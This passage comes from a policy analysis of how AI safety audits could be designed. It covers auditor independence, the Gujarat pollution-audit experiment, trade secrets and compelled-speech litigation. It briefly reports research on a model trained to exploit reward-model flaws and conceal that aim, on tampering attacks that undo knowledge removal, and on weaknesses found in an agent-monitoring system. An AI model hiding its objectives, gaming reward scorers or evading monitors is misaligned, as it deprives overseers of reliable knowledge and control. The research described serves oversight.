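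The EPA estimates that the whole proposal, which covers much more than audits, would save companies about $235 million to $242 million a year. The agency also wants to remove burdens where no specific data show that the current standards reduce accidents. The audit requirement could not have met that test, because officials kept withdrawing it before it produced any data, which also leaves supporters without evidence that it works. An experiment with pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat provides better evidence on environmental auditors. It tested what happens when the inspected company chooses and pays its auditor.

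The Illinois audit could end the same way if the FRONTIER Act displaces it. To learn whether AI audits work, a legislature would have to let at least a few audit cycles run and collect the results.

### Which features the AI laws have

These cases show how a disclosure system can fail when one of these features is missing. They cannot show how much each feature contributes to safety, because they are single cases from fields that differ in many ways.

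| Feature | Illinois Act | FRONTIER Act as introduced | EU rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duty to submit bad results | Auditor can request them; officials receive summaries and a redacted audit report | IVO can request them; officials receive its full report | Signatories of the Code of Practice send test results by release; other developers answer requests |
| Power to withhold approval | None; the state can seek fines | No approval stage, but officials can suspend a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk | No approval stage, but officials can order a model's withdrawal |
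| Penalty for concealment | Up to $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | Up to $1 million per violation per day | Up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover |
| Expertise | Mostly the private auditor's | Mostly the licensed IVO's, under a new federal office | 40 safety staff and a panel of 60 outside experts |

A duty to submit bad results has the best evidence behind it and would probably be the easiest to add. The EU comes closest to imposing one, but the Code is voluntary and a developer could still leave out a test run. Under the American laws, developers mostly have to submit such results only when a reviewer asks. Boeing's unsent hazard assessment shows the weakness of that approach. If developers always had to send a short list of documents, including every result above a warning level and every written objection from staff, less would depend on the reviewer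 happening to ask for the right ones.

None of the three laws requires approval before a release, so officials must find a danger and act on it, whereas Kelsey could wait for better evidence. Jayapal's charter bill is closer to the drug model because it includes government tests before release. Full approval takes too long to be easily justified for every new version of a chatbot. It is easier to defend for the few models that cross a critical threshold, where a delay of several months might be worthwhile. Internal models would remain a problem, because a company can use them without seeking permission to sell them.

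Penalties must be large enough to deter companies, and someone must be able to discover the violation. The EU's maximum is the only one of the three that rises with a company's turnover. For a developer with €20 billion in turnover, it would be €600 million. DuPont's settlement was a record, but it was small relative to the company's sales. The FRONTIER Act's prison terms apply only to wilful violations of emergency orders, not to hiding a test result, whereas the Gree executives went to prison for failing to report.

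Expertise may be the hardest part to supply by legislation. The FDA's drug centre employs thousands of people, many of them doctors, statisticians and chemists who can challenge a company's analysis. The FAA has skilled engineers too, but it did not do its own detailed analysis of MCAS until January 2019, more than two months after the first crash. Several of its certification engineers told the inspector general that this was the first time they had seen a full picture of how the software worked.

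## Can auditors paid by developers be independent, and are there enough of them?

Under the Illinois Act and the FRONTIER Act, the developer would choose and pay its private auditor and could replace it. An auditor that reports a serious failing may lose the client and become known among other developers as difficult to work with. An auditor that wants its contract renewed therefore has a reason to choose the milder interpretation when a test result is ambiguous.

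Auditors want developers to keep working with them, so the risk of losing access can matter as much as the risk of losing a fee. METR doesn't charge developers for its risk assessments, but Rif Saurous, a member of its staff, told a California Senate hearing in October 2026 that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships with the [AI] labs", according to CalMatters. Saurous was describing a weakness in his own organisation's position, which makes him more credible, but his remark doesn't show that METR has ever softened a finding.

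### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on auditors paid by the companies they audit comes from factories in Gujarat, a state in western India. Since 1996, Gujarat has required many of its more polluting factories to submit a yearly environmental audit. Each factory hires a private firm, which visits three times a year, measures air and water pollution, and reports to the state regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board. A factory that submits no audit can lose its water and electricity.

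Some auditors were probably inventing readings, despite rules against cheating that looked strict. Factories paid an average of about $480 for an audit, but proper sampling at a textile factory, the most common kind, cost about $800. Under the rules, audit teams needed a new certificate every two years and could take on at most 15 factories a year. No firm could audit the same factory for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off a firm that filed inaccurate reports.

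Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a new audit system with the regulator's help. They listed 633 factories around Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities, and randomly assigned half to the new system. After removing factories that turned out not to need an audit, they had 233 under the new system and 240 under the old one.

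Under the new system, the researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random, and the factory had to accept it. A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of about $900, enough to cover the work and a small profit. Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, the researchers also tied auditors' pay to how closely their readings matched the repeat readings. The most accurate half earned about $1,050 per audit, and the least accurate quarter earned about $700.

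Near the end of the second year, the engineers also repeated readings at some factories under the old system, without warning the auditors. The researchers could then compare auditors' reports with actual air and water pollution under both systems.

| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Readings of all pollutants that auditors falsely reported as within the limit | 29% | About 5% |
| Readings of airborne particles that auditors reported just below the limit | 73% | 39% |
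| Readings of airborne particles that engineers found just below the limit | 19% | 14% |

Auditors under the old system reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for airborne particles, while the engineers found that 59% did. The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80% but did not end them, since auditors still reported too many readings just below the limit.

In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both systems at once, auditing some factories that had hired them and others they had been assigned. They reported compliance less often at the assigned factories, so the improvement didn't come simply from replacing dishonest firms with honest ones.

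About six months after the last audits, factories under the new system also polluted less than those under the old one, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. A few very dirty old-system factories contributed to the gap. When the researchers capped the most extreme readings, the gap shrank to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations, although they had reasons to think those readings were genuine.

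Almost all of the reduction came from the dirtiest factories, and the share of readings within the limit barely changed. The regulator's penalties may explain this. Officials threatened closure or cut off the power in fewer than 10% of cases when a reading was up to 1.5 times the limit, but in more than 70% when it was above ten times the limit.

Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as a package, so they can't say how much each contributed. Reported pollution rose sharply when the accuracy bonuses began, which suggests the bonuses helped, but no group of factories had the other changes without the bonuses that year. The researchers also argue that the changes depend on each other. A central fund does little if factories can still choose a lenient auditor, and an assigned auditor can still take a side payment if nobody repeats its readings.

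In January 2015 the regulator adopted a permanent scheme with random assignment, according to J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*. 3ie's *Improved Gujarat’s third-party environmental audit norms* adds that the scheme includes a set fee and repeat checks. Both organisations had a stake in the study, J-PAL through its affiliated economists and 3ie as a funder. The scheme's adoption suggests that officials found it workable, but doesn't show that the gains lasted. The experiment covered only two years, and the researchers warned that the engineers might eventually collude with the auditors.

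### From 473 factories to about ten developers

A frontier AI audit market would have far fewer clients, perhaps around ten. The European Commission sent its security questions to about that many companies with the most advanced models.

An auditor with so few clients depends more on each one. A Gujarat team with a full load lost one fifteenth of its work if a factory dropped it, but an AI auditor with three equal clients would lose a third. But a developer that must have an auditor can't easily dismiss one if few others are qualified. Duflo and colleagues think auditors in concentrated markets may have better incentives, because their reputations matter more. They add that recent American experience suggests reputation is not enough without public oversight.

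Auditors could still be assigned by lot with ten developers, but a new draw every year would be wasteful. An auditor in Gujarat could learn what it needed in a day's visit, whereas an AI auditor may need months to understand a company's models, logs and procedures. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments where auditors must put a lot of work into learning about a client. Researchers would also struggle to measure a reform's effect on ten companies, so a legislature could not expect an experiment like Gujarat's to establish whether the reform worked.

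Repeat checks would work for test scores, such as those in the virus-test case, but not for the judgement of whether a score is acceptable. Auditors who expected a second team to repeat their tests might therefore take more care over the scores but not over their conclusions.

Gujarat also started from a worse position, because its old audits were so cheap and unreliable that almost any serious reform might have improved them. AI evaluators may have less room to improve, since METR has published criticism of Anthropic's central claim about one risk, which a captured auditor would not do. A market of commercial auditors working under a legal mandate could be worse than the small group of volunteers and nonprofits that does the work now.

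More honest pollution reports changed behaviour where factories feared severe penalties. In Illinois, an accurate AI audit may therefore change little if the developer faces a fine of at most $1 million for a first violation.

### The credit-rating comparison

The Gujarat reform stopped auditors from competing for clients, whereas the IVO system relies on that competition. Andrew Freedman, who heads Fathom, has argued that licensed organisations working to government standards could "insulate the facts" from the "coercive choices" of politics. The policy analyst Keller Scholl replied in *Don't let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety* that such a market would reward the quickest, cheapest and least demanding auditors.

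Scholl's main example is credit rating agencies, private firms that grade how likely borrowers are to repay. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks bundled loans into packages and paid agencies to grade them. If one agency would not give a package the top grade, the bank could go to another. He points out that these agencies had government certification, as IVOs would. Their penalties came about a decade later and never threatened their survival, while an agency that refused to give the top grade would have lost business immediately.

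A 2011 study by Strobl and Xia, cited by Duflo and colleagues, also supports the comparison. It looked at companies rated by two agencies, one paid by the companies and the other by investors. The gap between the two ratings was wider where the agency paid by companies seemed to have more business at stake.

Scholl also doubts that customers would demand strict auditors. People buying a building want it to meet the fire code because they could be hurt in a fire. But most of the harm from an AI catastrophe would fall on people other than the buyer, so some buyers might see a lenient auditor as a sign that the developer concentrates on useful features.

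Advocates of IVOs answer part of this. Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* proposes that the company building a system, the organisation testing it and the body setting the standard should all be separate. Rating agencies largely used their own methods to decide what deserved a top grade, but an IVO would have to apply a public standard and could lose its licence if it didn't. There is also some evidence that markets can reward accuracy, as Duflo and colleagues report signs that more accurate auditors could charge higher prices even in Gujarat's old market.

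But even with the three roles separated, the developer still chooses who tests its system, and officials would struggle to notice bad work when catastrophes are rare. Under the FRONTIER Act, the government would receive every IVO report, but a developer that disliked a report could look for a more lenient IVO.

Scholl considers random assignment and finds that it would remove the competition that is supposed to produce better tests. The Gujarat bonuses suggest a way to keep auditors competing. Officials could assign the auditors, then give more work or higher pay to those whose results held up best when a second team repeated the tests. Auditors would then compete to satisfy the public body that assigns the work rather than the company under audit. This would encourage better measurement more than better judgement, for the same reason that repeat checks would.

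### California's rules for auditors

On 9 September 2026, Governor Newsom signed two laws that regulate AI auditors but do not require any developer to hire one. AB 1405 requires auditors to register, and SB 813 creates a voluntary higher tier for independent verification organizations (IVOs).

From 1 January 2029, only registered auditors may offer or carry out a "covered" audit in California, according to a law firm's article on Mondaq. The register should open in 2027. A covered audit examines the controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law. METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports might fall outside this definition, because they assess an argument about danger rather than compliance with a Californian statute.

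Under AB 1405, an auditor can't accept an audit if a financial, business, employment or other interest would reasonably be expected to impair its objectivity. It also can't evaluate its own earlier work, or assign anyone who was responsible for the subject of the audit at the audited company within the past 12 months. Each report must describe the limits of the audit and say whether the company followed its own safety standards. Auditors must keep their reports and supporting documents for at least ten years, which would let investigators return to an old audit after an accident.

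California's Government Operations Agency can investigate violations, remove an auditor from the register and refer the case to the Attorney General. The state accountancy board coordinates enforcement for licensed accountants, whom the law treats as already meeting some of the requirements on independence and reporting.

An auditor's hope of being hired again is a business interest that could plausibly impair objectivity. If officials read the rule that strictly, few commercial auditors could take any work, so officials will probably apply it only to more direct conflicts. Gujarat also had certificates, limits on repeat work and the threat of removal, but its auditors still filed false reports for the factories that chose and paid them. California's conflict rules are fuller, but developers still choose their auditors.

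To become an IVO under SB 813, an auditor must show that it can assess AI risks and identify suitable ways to measure them. The agency has until 1 May 2027 to publish the criteria for granting, suspending and ending this status. IVOs must report each year to the agency and the legislature on their methods, changes in how they are run, and any funding that bears on their independence. These reports could reveal that an auditor depends on one client, which a developer's customers would otherwise never see.

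According to a California State Assembly committee analysis, an earlier version of SB 813 would have created a state commission to write two standards for auditors to apply, a minimum one for legal compliance and an advanced one for systems that go well beyond it. The final laws that Newsom signed regulate auditors but don't settle what a good audit involves. He then asked his panel of experts whether the state should define an adequate AI audit, Jefferson Public Radio reported.

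An IVO audit is optional, so developers need a reason to want one. SB 813 gives audited developers some help if someone later sues them over harm caused by a model, and a customer might also ask for an audit. Careless developers can still skip the audit, a problem Brundage and colleagues feared with any voluntary system.

### Assignment and payment

Newsom's panel suggested in November that California consider having state officials assign audits. Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, told Jefferson Public Radio that companies and governments should pool money for evaluators. She cited the rating agencies as the mistake to avoid. Anthropic has also endorsed pooled payment.

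The Gujarat study suggests combining pooled payment with assigned auditors and adding repeat checks. Pooled payment alone would not be enough, because even METR, which takes no fee, depends on developers for access. Officials could address this by assigning auditors and guaranteeing their access. They would also need to protect their choices from lobbying, and a random draw among qualified auditors would be harder to influence than an official's preference.

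Compulsory rotation is a milder option. Three former SEC chairmen recommended it for financial auditors when Congress was working on the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, but Congress left it out. Gujarat's three-year limit did not prevent false reports. Rotation may still prevent an auditor from growing too close to one company, but the next auditor has the same reason to please the client.

In September, more than 200 AI researchers and evaluators signed a letter proposing a different remedy. They want evaluators to keep full editorial control and disclose their conflicts of interest. They also want companies to give several evaluation groups the same access as their own safety staff. Two groups at the same company could check each other's results, and it would be easy to notice if the company dismissed the stricter one. Using two groups would also require twice as many evaluators.

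### How many evaluators there are

METR, which works inside both Anthropic and OpenAI, lists 25 technical and seven operations staff on its website, apart from its leaders and policy team. It has not accepted money from AI companies and won't take donations from employees of frontier developers. Most of its income comes from donors and a small part from a contract to advise the EU's AI Office. AI companies do give it access to their models and free use of them, according to METR's *Featured Research*.

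These rules remove the most obvious conflict but leave some dependence on the companies. If a developer withdrew its free credits, METR would have to pay for a great deal of computing. OpenAI supplied $400,000 worth of credits for the Hugging Face investigation. Donors who give because AI seems dangerous may also be more impressed by an alarming report than by a reassuring one.

Money seems to be less of a constraint than it was. In its *November 2025 progress report*, METR sought about $5 million for each of its three main lines of work in the following year. By August 2026, it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months, according to its *Updates*. If an AAL-2 audit costs about a million dollars, as Brundage and colleagues estimate, audits of ten developers would cost about $10 million a year. The developers could easily afford that, and it would be odd for charities to pay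 for companies this large to meet their legal duties.

Evaluators are hard to find. Anthropic gave six METR employees access. If ten developers each took six evaluators, the ten would need 60 in total, more than twice as many as METR's listed technical staff. Some of METR's specialists also do research or design new tests, so they can't audit full-time.

METR published at least ten reviews, tests or investigations of AI companies between March and early November 2026. Nine concerned only Anthropic or OpenAI, and the other, the Frontier Risk Report, also covered Google and Meta. For one of them, a single METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its own AI agents and found several new weaknesses. One employee each from METR and Redwood Research later did similar work at OpenAI. Small teams can therefore produce useful findings on a narrow question,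 but auditing a whole company every year is a much bigger job.

Apollo Research, Transluce, Goodfire, SecureBio and Faculty add to the supply of auditors, though each has so far taken on limited assignments at the leading developers. Large accounting firms could provide many more people. They already audit online platforms under the Digital Services Act, and checking whether a company followed its own framework is similar work. For less familiar work, they could rely on outside experts, as the Illinois Act allows. But several firms might hire the same few specialists, so a list of ten registered auditors could overstate the number of independent opinions available.

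Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology and his colleagues also warn in their guidelines that evaluations can require experts in fields as different as cybersecurity, privacy and mental health. An audit of catastrophic risk can leave out some of these, but it needs someone who knows enough biology to judge the virus questions.

### Why the experts work for developers

Only a few companies train frontier models, so few people learn how the models behave during training or how the companies' internal safeguards fail. An outside researcher can study a released product for years without seeing a training log. The developers also have the computing power that large experiments need.

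METR's *Careers* advertises base salaries competitive with those of the top AI companies, a sign that METR competes with them for staff. But a fast-growing company can also offer shares, which a matching salary doesn't replace. An older post, *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role*, listed access to companies and hiring among the factors that would determine whether METR could act as an auditor. It also raised the concern that audits would take people away from developing better evaluation methods.

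Auditors will want to recruit from the companies they audit. A former OpenAI engineer would know which logs to ask for, but might also have friends or shares in the company. Under AB 1405, she could not audit work she had been responsible for at OpenAI until a year after leaving, though she could audit Anthropic immediately if she had no other conflict. Moves from auditor to developer may be harder to police, because an evaluator who hopes to work for a developer one day has a reason to be agreeable now, and that hope is hard to prove.

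Outsiders can gain the missing knowledge by working inside developers, but this also brings them closer to the people they assess, as Andersen's permanent offices at Enron did. Some psychologists and economists, whose work Duflo and colleagues discuss, argue that auditors can't stay impartial once they are deeply involved in a client's interests. The Gujarat experiment is encouraging because better incentives changed what the same audit firms reported. But those auditors spent about three days a year at each factory, so the experiment provides little evidence about evaluators who share an office with a developer's staff for months.

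## Would disclosure expose trade secrets or create security risks?

Evaluators who share an office with a developer's staff for months learn things that would help its rivals. NetChoice, one of the industry groups that opposed the Illinois bill, objected to the June draft of the federal bill on these grounds. Its policy director, Patrick Hedger, warned in the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) that the draft's audits and data-sharing rules "could risk entrepreneurs' trade secrets and private records".

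The risk of exposing trade secrets is greater because so few organisations can do the audits. METR has assignments at both Anthropic and OpenAI, so one careless employee could expose the secrets of two rivals. A foreign intelligence service might also find it easier to hack a small nonprofit than a large technology company. Even an honest auditor could pass on a secret by accident, and a court could not undo the disclosure once a rival had read it. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to spread good practice among their clients, but a developer may regard its best practices as its own property.

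Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, has made a similar argument in court against California's AB 2013, which since January 2026 has required developers to publish summaries of their training data. In its complaint, xAI calls the law a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime", according to Bloomberg Law's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025). In a later motion, quoted in Law360's *XAI Seeks To Block Calif. GenAI Training Data Disclosure Law*, the company claims that the law "hands competitors a roadmap". These filings give NetChoice only limited support, because they concern summaries that any rival can read, and rivals should not see what a developer discloses to a confidential auditor.

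Anthropic and OpenAI, which have at least as many secrets to lose, both endorsed the Illinois bill. They apparently think they can manage the risk, at least under a law that lets them restrict how auditors work.

### What needs protecting

A risk file mixes material that could cause very different kinds of harm if it leaked.

| Content | Examples | Who might misuse it | What an auditor usually needs |
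|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial know-how | Training methods, choice of data, product plans | Rivals | Enough detail to follow the safety argument |
| Model weights and security details | The model itself, access controls, unfixed weaknesses | Thieves and foreign intelligence services | The ability to run and examine the model, without a copy |
| Hazardous findings | Virus questions and answers, working ways around safeguards | Anyone who wants to hurt people | Full results, which a few specialists can read |

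If know-how leaks, the developer loses money, and a court can order the person responsible to pay. Stolen weights give the thief a working copy of the model that nobody can take back. A leaked evaluation answer about how to make a virus more dangerous could hurt people with no connection to the company. Because the developer would bear little of that harm, it can't be the only judge of how carefully an auditor must handle such answers.

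Much of the information an auditor most needs is not hazardous. In the hypothetical virus-test case, the auditor could learn both scores, the dates, the model versions and the manager's reply without seeing any of the virus questions. The public could safely read most of that too. The objection is much more persuasive as a reason to withhold particular pages of a risk file than as a reason to withhold the whole file.

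### What trade-secret law requires

Under the federal Defend Trade Secrets Act, information is a trade secret if its owner has taken reasonable measures to keep it secret and it has economic value because others don't generally know it. PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026) notes that California's definition is similar.

A company that shows a document to an auditor under a confidentiality agreement has still taken "reasonable measures" to protect it, so the document remains a trade secret, just as it does when the company shows it to an employee. Brundage and colleagues point out that companies already share sensitive information with financial auditors, potential buyers, product-testing laboratories and the security specialists they hire to attack their systems. If the auditor breaks the agreement, the developer can sue for damages and ask a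 court to stop anyone who obtained the secret improperly from using it. The right to damages offers less protection when the auditor is a small nonprofit that could not pay for the loss.

Hattingh (2026) explains in *xAI's Trade Secrets Challenge and the Future of AI Transparency* that companies can more easily claim secrecy for specific instructions, such as a recipe, than for general descriptions that give little away. A developer's exact method of filtering training data could well qualify as a trade secret. It is harder to see how a rival would profit from knowing that staff had tested an old version of a model without its search tool. That fact would embarrass the company, but that alone wouldn't make it a trade secret.

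The Defend Trade Secrets Act also has an exception that could help the engineer in the virus-test case. It protects people from trade-secret liability when they reveal a secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, solely to report a suspected violation of law. The exception does not mention private auditors, so she would be safer telling the Attorney General about the 66 than telling the auditor.

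### Copies held by the government

Giving a risk file to a regulator, rather than a private auditor, exposes it to public records requests. The federal Freedom of Information Act lets anyone request government records, and the states have similar laws. Officials may refuse a request only if an exemption covers the record.

The federal exemption for business secrets covers trade secrets and confidential commercial or financial information. The Supreme Court interpreted it broadly in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019), a case about a South Dakota newspaper's request for the amounts individual shops received from food-stamp customers. The Court dropped the lower courts' requirement of proof that publication would cause substantial competitive harm. It held that commercial information is confidential at least when its owner normally keeps it private and gives it to the government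 under an assurance of privacy.

That ruling helps developers, but it is better suited to protecting training methods than hazardous findings. To withhold answers about viruses under this exemption, an official would have to argue that they were commercial information, when the real reason is public safety. A legislature can avoid this problem by writing a specific exemption, as Illinois did for unredacted audit reports and auditors' working papers.

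The text of the FRONTIER Act, from the U.S. House of Representatives, exempts the IVOs' assessment reports and supporting materials from public requests, but its section on compliance audits has no matching exemption. Protection for any unredacted copies the Under Secretary received under that section would therefore depend on the general exemption and on how officials applied it.

An exemption also does not prevent hacking. In 2016 intruders broke into the SEC's filing system and took companies' unpublished earnings reports, which traders used to make more than $4 million. Deloitte, one of the largest audit firms, confirmed in 2017 that attackers had entered its email system, though it said that few clients were affected. Companies still file accounts and hire auditors despite this risk. A leak of hazardous findings could do far more damage, so regulators could read that material at the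 developer's offices and keep no copy.

### Does compulsory disclosure take property?

The Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution bars the government from taking private property for public use without paying for it. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court held that this protection can cover trade secrets.

Monsanto had given the EPA research on its pesticides to get permission to sell them. It objected when Congress let the agency publish health and safety data and use one company's research to assess another company's product. The Supreme Court's ruling depended on when Monsanto had submitted each study. Between 1972 and 1978 the law had guaranteed that trade secrets would stay confidential, so revealing studies from those years could be a taking of Monsanto's property. From October 1978 companies knew the new rules, and a company that submitted a study anyway could not reasonably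 expect secrecy. Even where there was a taking, the usual remedy was payment, and Monsanto could not use its claim to block the law.

On this reasoning, an AI law is safer if it gives developers early notice. Illinois gave about eighteen months' notice of its audit duty, so a developer that writes a risk file in 2028 will know that an auditor may read it, but there is more room for dispute over older files.

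AI developers could argue, however, that they have received nothing in exchange for their secrets, because they need no permit to sell a model. They could cite *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), in which the Supreme Court described permission to sell a hazardous pesticide as a valuable government benefit but said that simply selling produce was not one.

Federal appeals courts have disagreed about laws that let a state publish trade secrets. In *Philip Morris v. Reilly* (2002), the appeals court in Boston rejected a Massachusetts law that made tobacco companies list each brand's ingredients and let the state publish the lists for the sake of public health. In *Pharm. Research & Mfrs. of Am. v. Stolfi* (2025), the Ninth Circuit, which covers California, Oregon and seven other western states, upheld an Oregon law that makes drug companies report their costs and prices. That law lets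 the state publish even trade secrets when the public interest requires it. The drug industry's trade association, PhRMA (2026), asked the Supreme Court to review the decision, arguing that under the ruling a drug company could never bring such a claim because it could never reasonably expect its secrets to stay secret. Oregon had not published any trade secrets, which made the claim harder to win. Neither decision binds the courts in Illinois.

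xAI's claim failed at its first test for a more basic reason. On 4 March 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend AB 2013 while the case continued. He accepted that a dataset could be a trade secret, but found that xAI had written mostly in generalities and had not shown that its own data or cleaning methods were distinctive, according to PPC Land. xAI can try again with more detail. But it would have to show that a high-level summary gives away something valuable, and Hattingh notes that Anthropic and OpenAI had already published theirs.

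A confidential audit is even harder to call a taking. Courts usually weigh the owner's economic loss, the character and purpose of the government's action, and what the owner could reasonably have expected when it invested. If rivals learn nothing from an audit, the secret keeps nearly all its value. Hattingh himself suggests that disclosure to regulators might serve some of the public interest behind AB 2013 in a more controlled way. He also expects California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act to be safer than AB 2013, because they concern deaths and billion-dollar losses and let companies withhold trade secrets.

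### Compelled speech

xAI's other main argument is that the state is forcing it to speak, and the right to redact trade secrets does not resolve that objection. The First Amendment limits laws that compel speech, and the outcome often depends on which test a court applies. Under "strict scrutiny", the state must show that the law serves a compelling interest and is narrowly tailored to it, and most laws fail. Under "intermediate scrutiny", which courts use for much commercial speech, the law must directly advance a substantial interest and go no further than necessary.

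In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), the Ninth Circuit applied strict scrutiny to a California law that made large social media companies report how they defined and handled content such as hate speech and disinformation. The state published the reports. The court held that this part of the law was probably unconstitutional because it made companies reveal their opinions on controversial subjects.

Oregon's law on drug prices fared better the following year in the Ninth Circuit, which treated the companies' reports as commercial speech and found that the reporting rules survived intermediate scrutiny, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Pharmaceutical Research and Manufacturers of America v. Stolfi*. The companies had to report facts about their own products to the state.

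Judge Bernal had to place AB 2013 somewhere between these cases. The law makes companies address the public directly, which usually triggers strict scrutiny, but he thought it probably regulated commercial speech because it helps customers compare products. Under the intermediate test, he saw a "distinct possibility" that xAI would win, but that was not enough to suspend the law.

The Ninth Circuit's preliminary decision of 9 November 2026 on two California climate laws made a distinction that matters for AI safety. Mayer Brown's *U.S. Court Of Appeals For The Ninth Circuit Issues Ruling* (2026) explains that the court let the state require companies to report emissions from their own operations and from the energy they buy. The court blocked requirements to report emissions elsewhere in their supply chains and to publish reports on their climate-related financial risks and what they are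 doing about them. It regarded the risk reports as subjective and ideological assessments and applied strict scrutiny. The case continues.

A published test score resembles the emissions figures because it is a fact about the company's own work, while a published statement that the remaining risk is acceptable looks more like the blocked climate reports. SB 53 requires public summaries of both test results and risk assessments, so a developer could use the ruling to challenge the risk assessment requirement. California could answer that a developer's view of its own product's dangers matters to customers and is hardly ideological. That seems a good answer, but it might not succeed, since the state no doubt thought its climate law was defensible too.

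A confidential audit raises fewer of these problems because the developer hands over existing records and says nothing to the public. Illinois, however, makes the developer publish the auditor's report on its own website, and a company could object to having to spread someone else's criticism of it. The state could reduce the risk of that objection by publishing the redacted report itself, which would also make companies easier to compare.

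A panel of Ninth Circuit judges heard xAI's appeal on 18 November. *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law* (Atkins, 2026) reported that the judges seemed sceptical of the company's case and cited the recent decisions on drug prices and climate. The court had not published a decision by 28 November, according to *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026).

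Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* warns that a broad ruling for the company, now called SpaceXAI, could also threaten the safety laws in California, Illinois and New York. The article quotes two opponents of the suit who think it will probably fail. One of them, Ben Rashkovich of Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, says repeated requests to suspend such laws could still keep information from the public while AI develops quickly. His group and California want the court to apply a more lenient test than Judge Bernal did, which would protect other disclosure laws better than a narrow victory would.

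### Reading without copying

Reviewers can examine most of the sensitive material without taking it away. Brundage and colleagues suggest showing the most secret parts to only some members of an audit team, at the developer's offices and under a strict confidentiality agreement.

Auditors can test the model on the developer's own servers, which protects the weights well because they stay where they are. The auditors can still examine the model's internal calculations, or retrain a copy to see what it does without its safeguards. But the developer's engineers have to build and maintain the tools, and the auditors have to trust that the model on the server is the one customers use.

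If a company can watch an auditor work, it could record the auditor's questions and train its next model to answer them well. Brundage and colleagues therefore want companies to promise not to view, keep or train on an auditor's test material without permission. They also suggest adding marked data to the tests so that auditors can later check whether a model has learned from them.

An auditor who reads 300 test logs in a locked room without taking notes may not notice that two of them are inconsistent, and can't show a puzzling answer to a virologist outside the room. She also leaves with no evidence that others could later use to check her work. California's AB 1405 will require auditors to keep their supporting documents for ten years, while the Illinois Act lets a developer forbid them from keeping anything.

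As a compromise, the auditor could keep a list of file names and dates, with a digital fingerprint of each file, while the developer stores the files. The list would be of little use to a rival, but it would let a regulator or a second auditor find the same evidence and tell whether anyone had altered it.

An AI system could also read material that is too sensitive to share and give the auditor a summary or answer her questions. Brundage and colleagues include this among the newer techniques. But the AI assistants in the Hugging Face investigation made errors, and an auditor who saw only summaries would be much less likely to catch such errors than that team, which could open the original transcripts. The auditor should at least be able to read a random sample of the originals on site.

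Some findings may be too dangerous for a private auditor to hold. The US National Nuclear Security Administration has tested Anthropic's models for nuclear-weapons risks in a classified setting, where government specialists could use knowledge that they are not allowed to share with a company. An auditor could rely on the conclusion of such a test without seeing the questions, but it should state that this part of its report depends on the government's assessment.

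Even with these measures, people could still reveal or use what they remember reading. But Anthropic already shares unredacted Risk Reports with at least 200 of its own employees, any of whom could leave for a rival. Within one company, six more readers under similar rules add comparatively little risk. The added risk comes mainly from auditors who work for several developers, and a developer could reasonably ask not to be assigned auditors who had recently worked at a close competitor.

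### What limited access hides

Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) argue for deeper access in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*. With "black-box" access, a tester can only send questions and read answers. "White-box" access lets the tester inspect and change the model's internal workings, and "outside-the-box" access covers documents, training data and the company's own test results. They argue that a tester limited to questions can easily miss rare failures and abilities that the model seldom shows. Their paper reviews earlier research and is more an argument than an experiment.

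Two later experiments support it. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a model to exploit known flaws in the systems that score AI answers, and to hide that aim. They then asked four teams to find out what was wrong with it. The three teams that could examine the model's weights and training data succeeded. The fourth, which could only question the model, failed.

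Four teams are too few to show how much access matters in general, and the fourth team may also have been less skilled or less lucky. The training data was especially helpful to the other three teams, and developers guard such data closely.

*Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (Che, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested methods meant to remove dangerous knowledge from a model. The researchers could undo even the best of these methods with no more than 16 steps of further training. A tester who only asked the model questions might have concluded that the knowledge was gone. For a model that never leaves the company's servers, the result matters mainly if someone steals the weights or customers can retrain it. An auditor would need to know about both possibilities before judging the safeguards.

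These experiments concern access to models. For company records, the evidence is mostly individual cases, such as the "PHASEONE" mistake that the investigators at OpenAI corrected once they had more transcripts. Such cases don't show how many errors a given restriction causes. That would be hard to measure without giving several teams different parts of the same file, which a developer could do with an old risk file that no longer contains valuable secrets.

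### How far a developer may restrict an auditor

Leaks and restrictions both have drawbacks, so a law should say how tightly a developer may restrict auditors and make any restrictions visible. The Illinois General Assembly left most of this to the developer. The FRONTIER Act follows Illinois for compliance audits but sets tighter rules for IVOs.

| | Illinois audit | FRONTIER Act compliance audit | FRONTIER Act IVO assessment |
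|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted reasons for restrictions | Trade secrets and confidential business information, cybersecurity, national security, public safety | The same | Trade secrets and confidential business information |
| Limit on restrictions | None stated | None stated | Must be reasonable and "narrowly tailored" |
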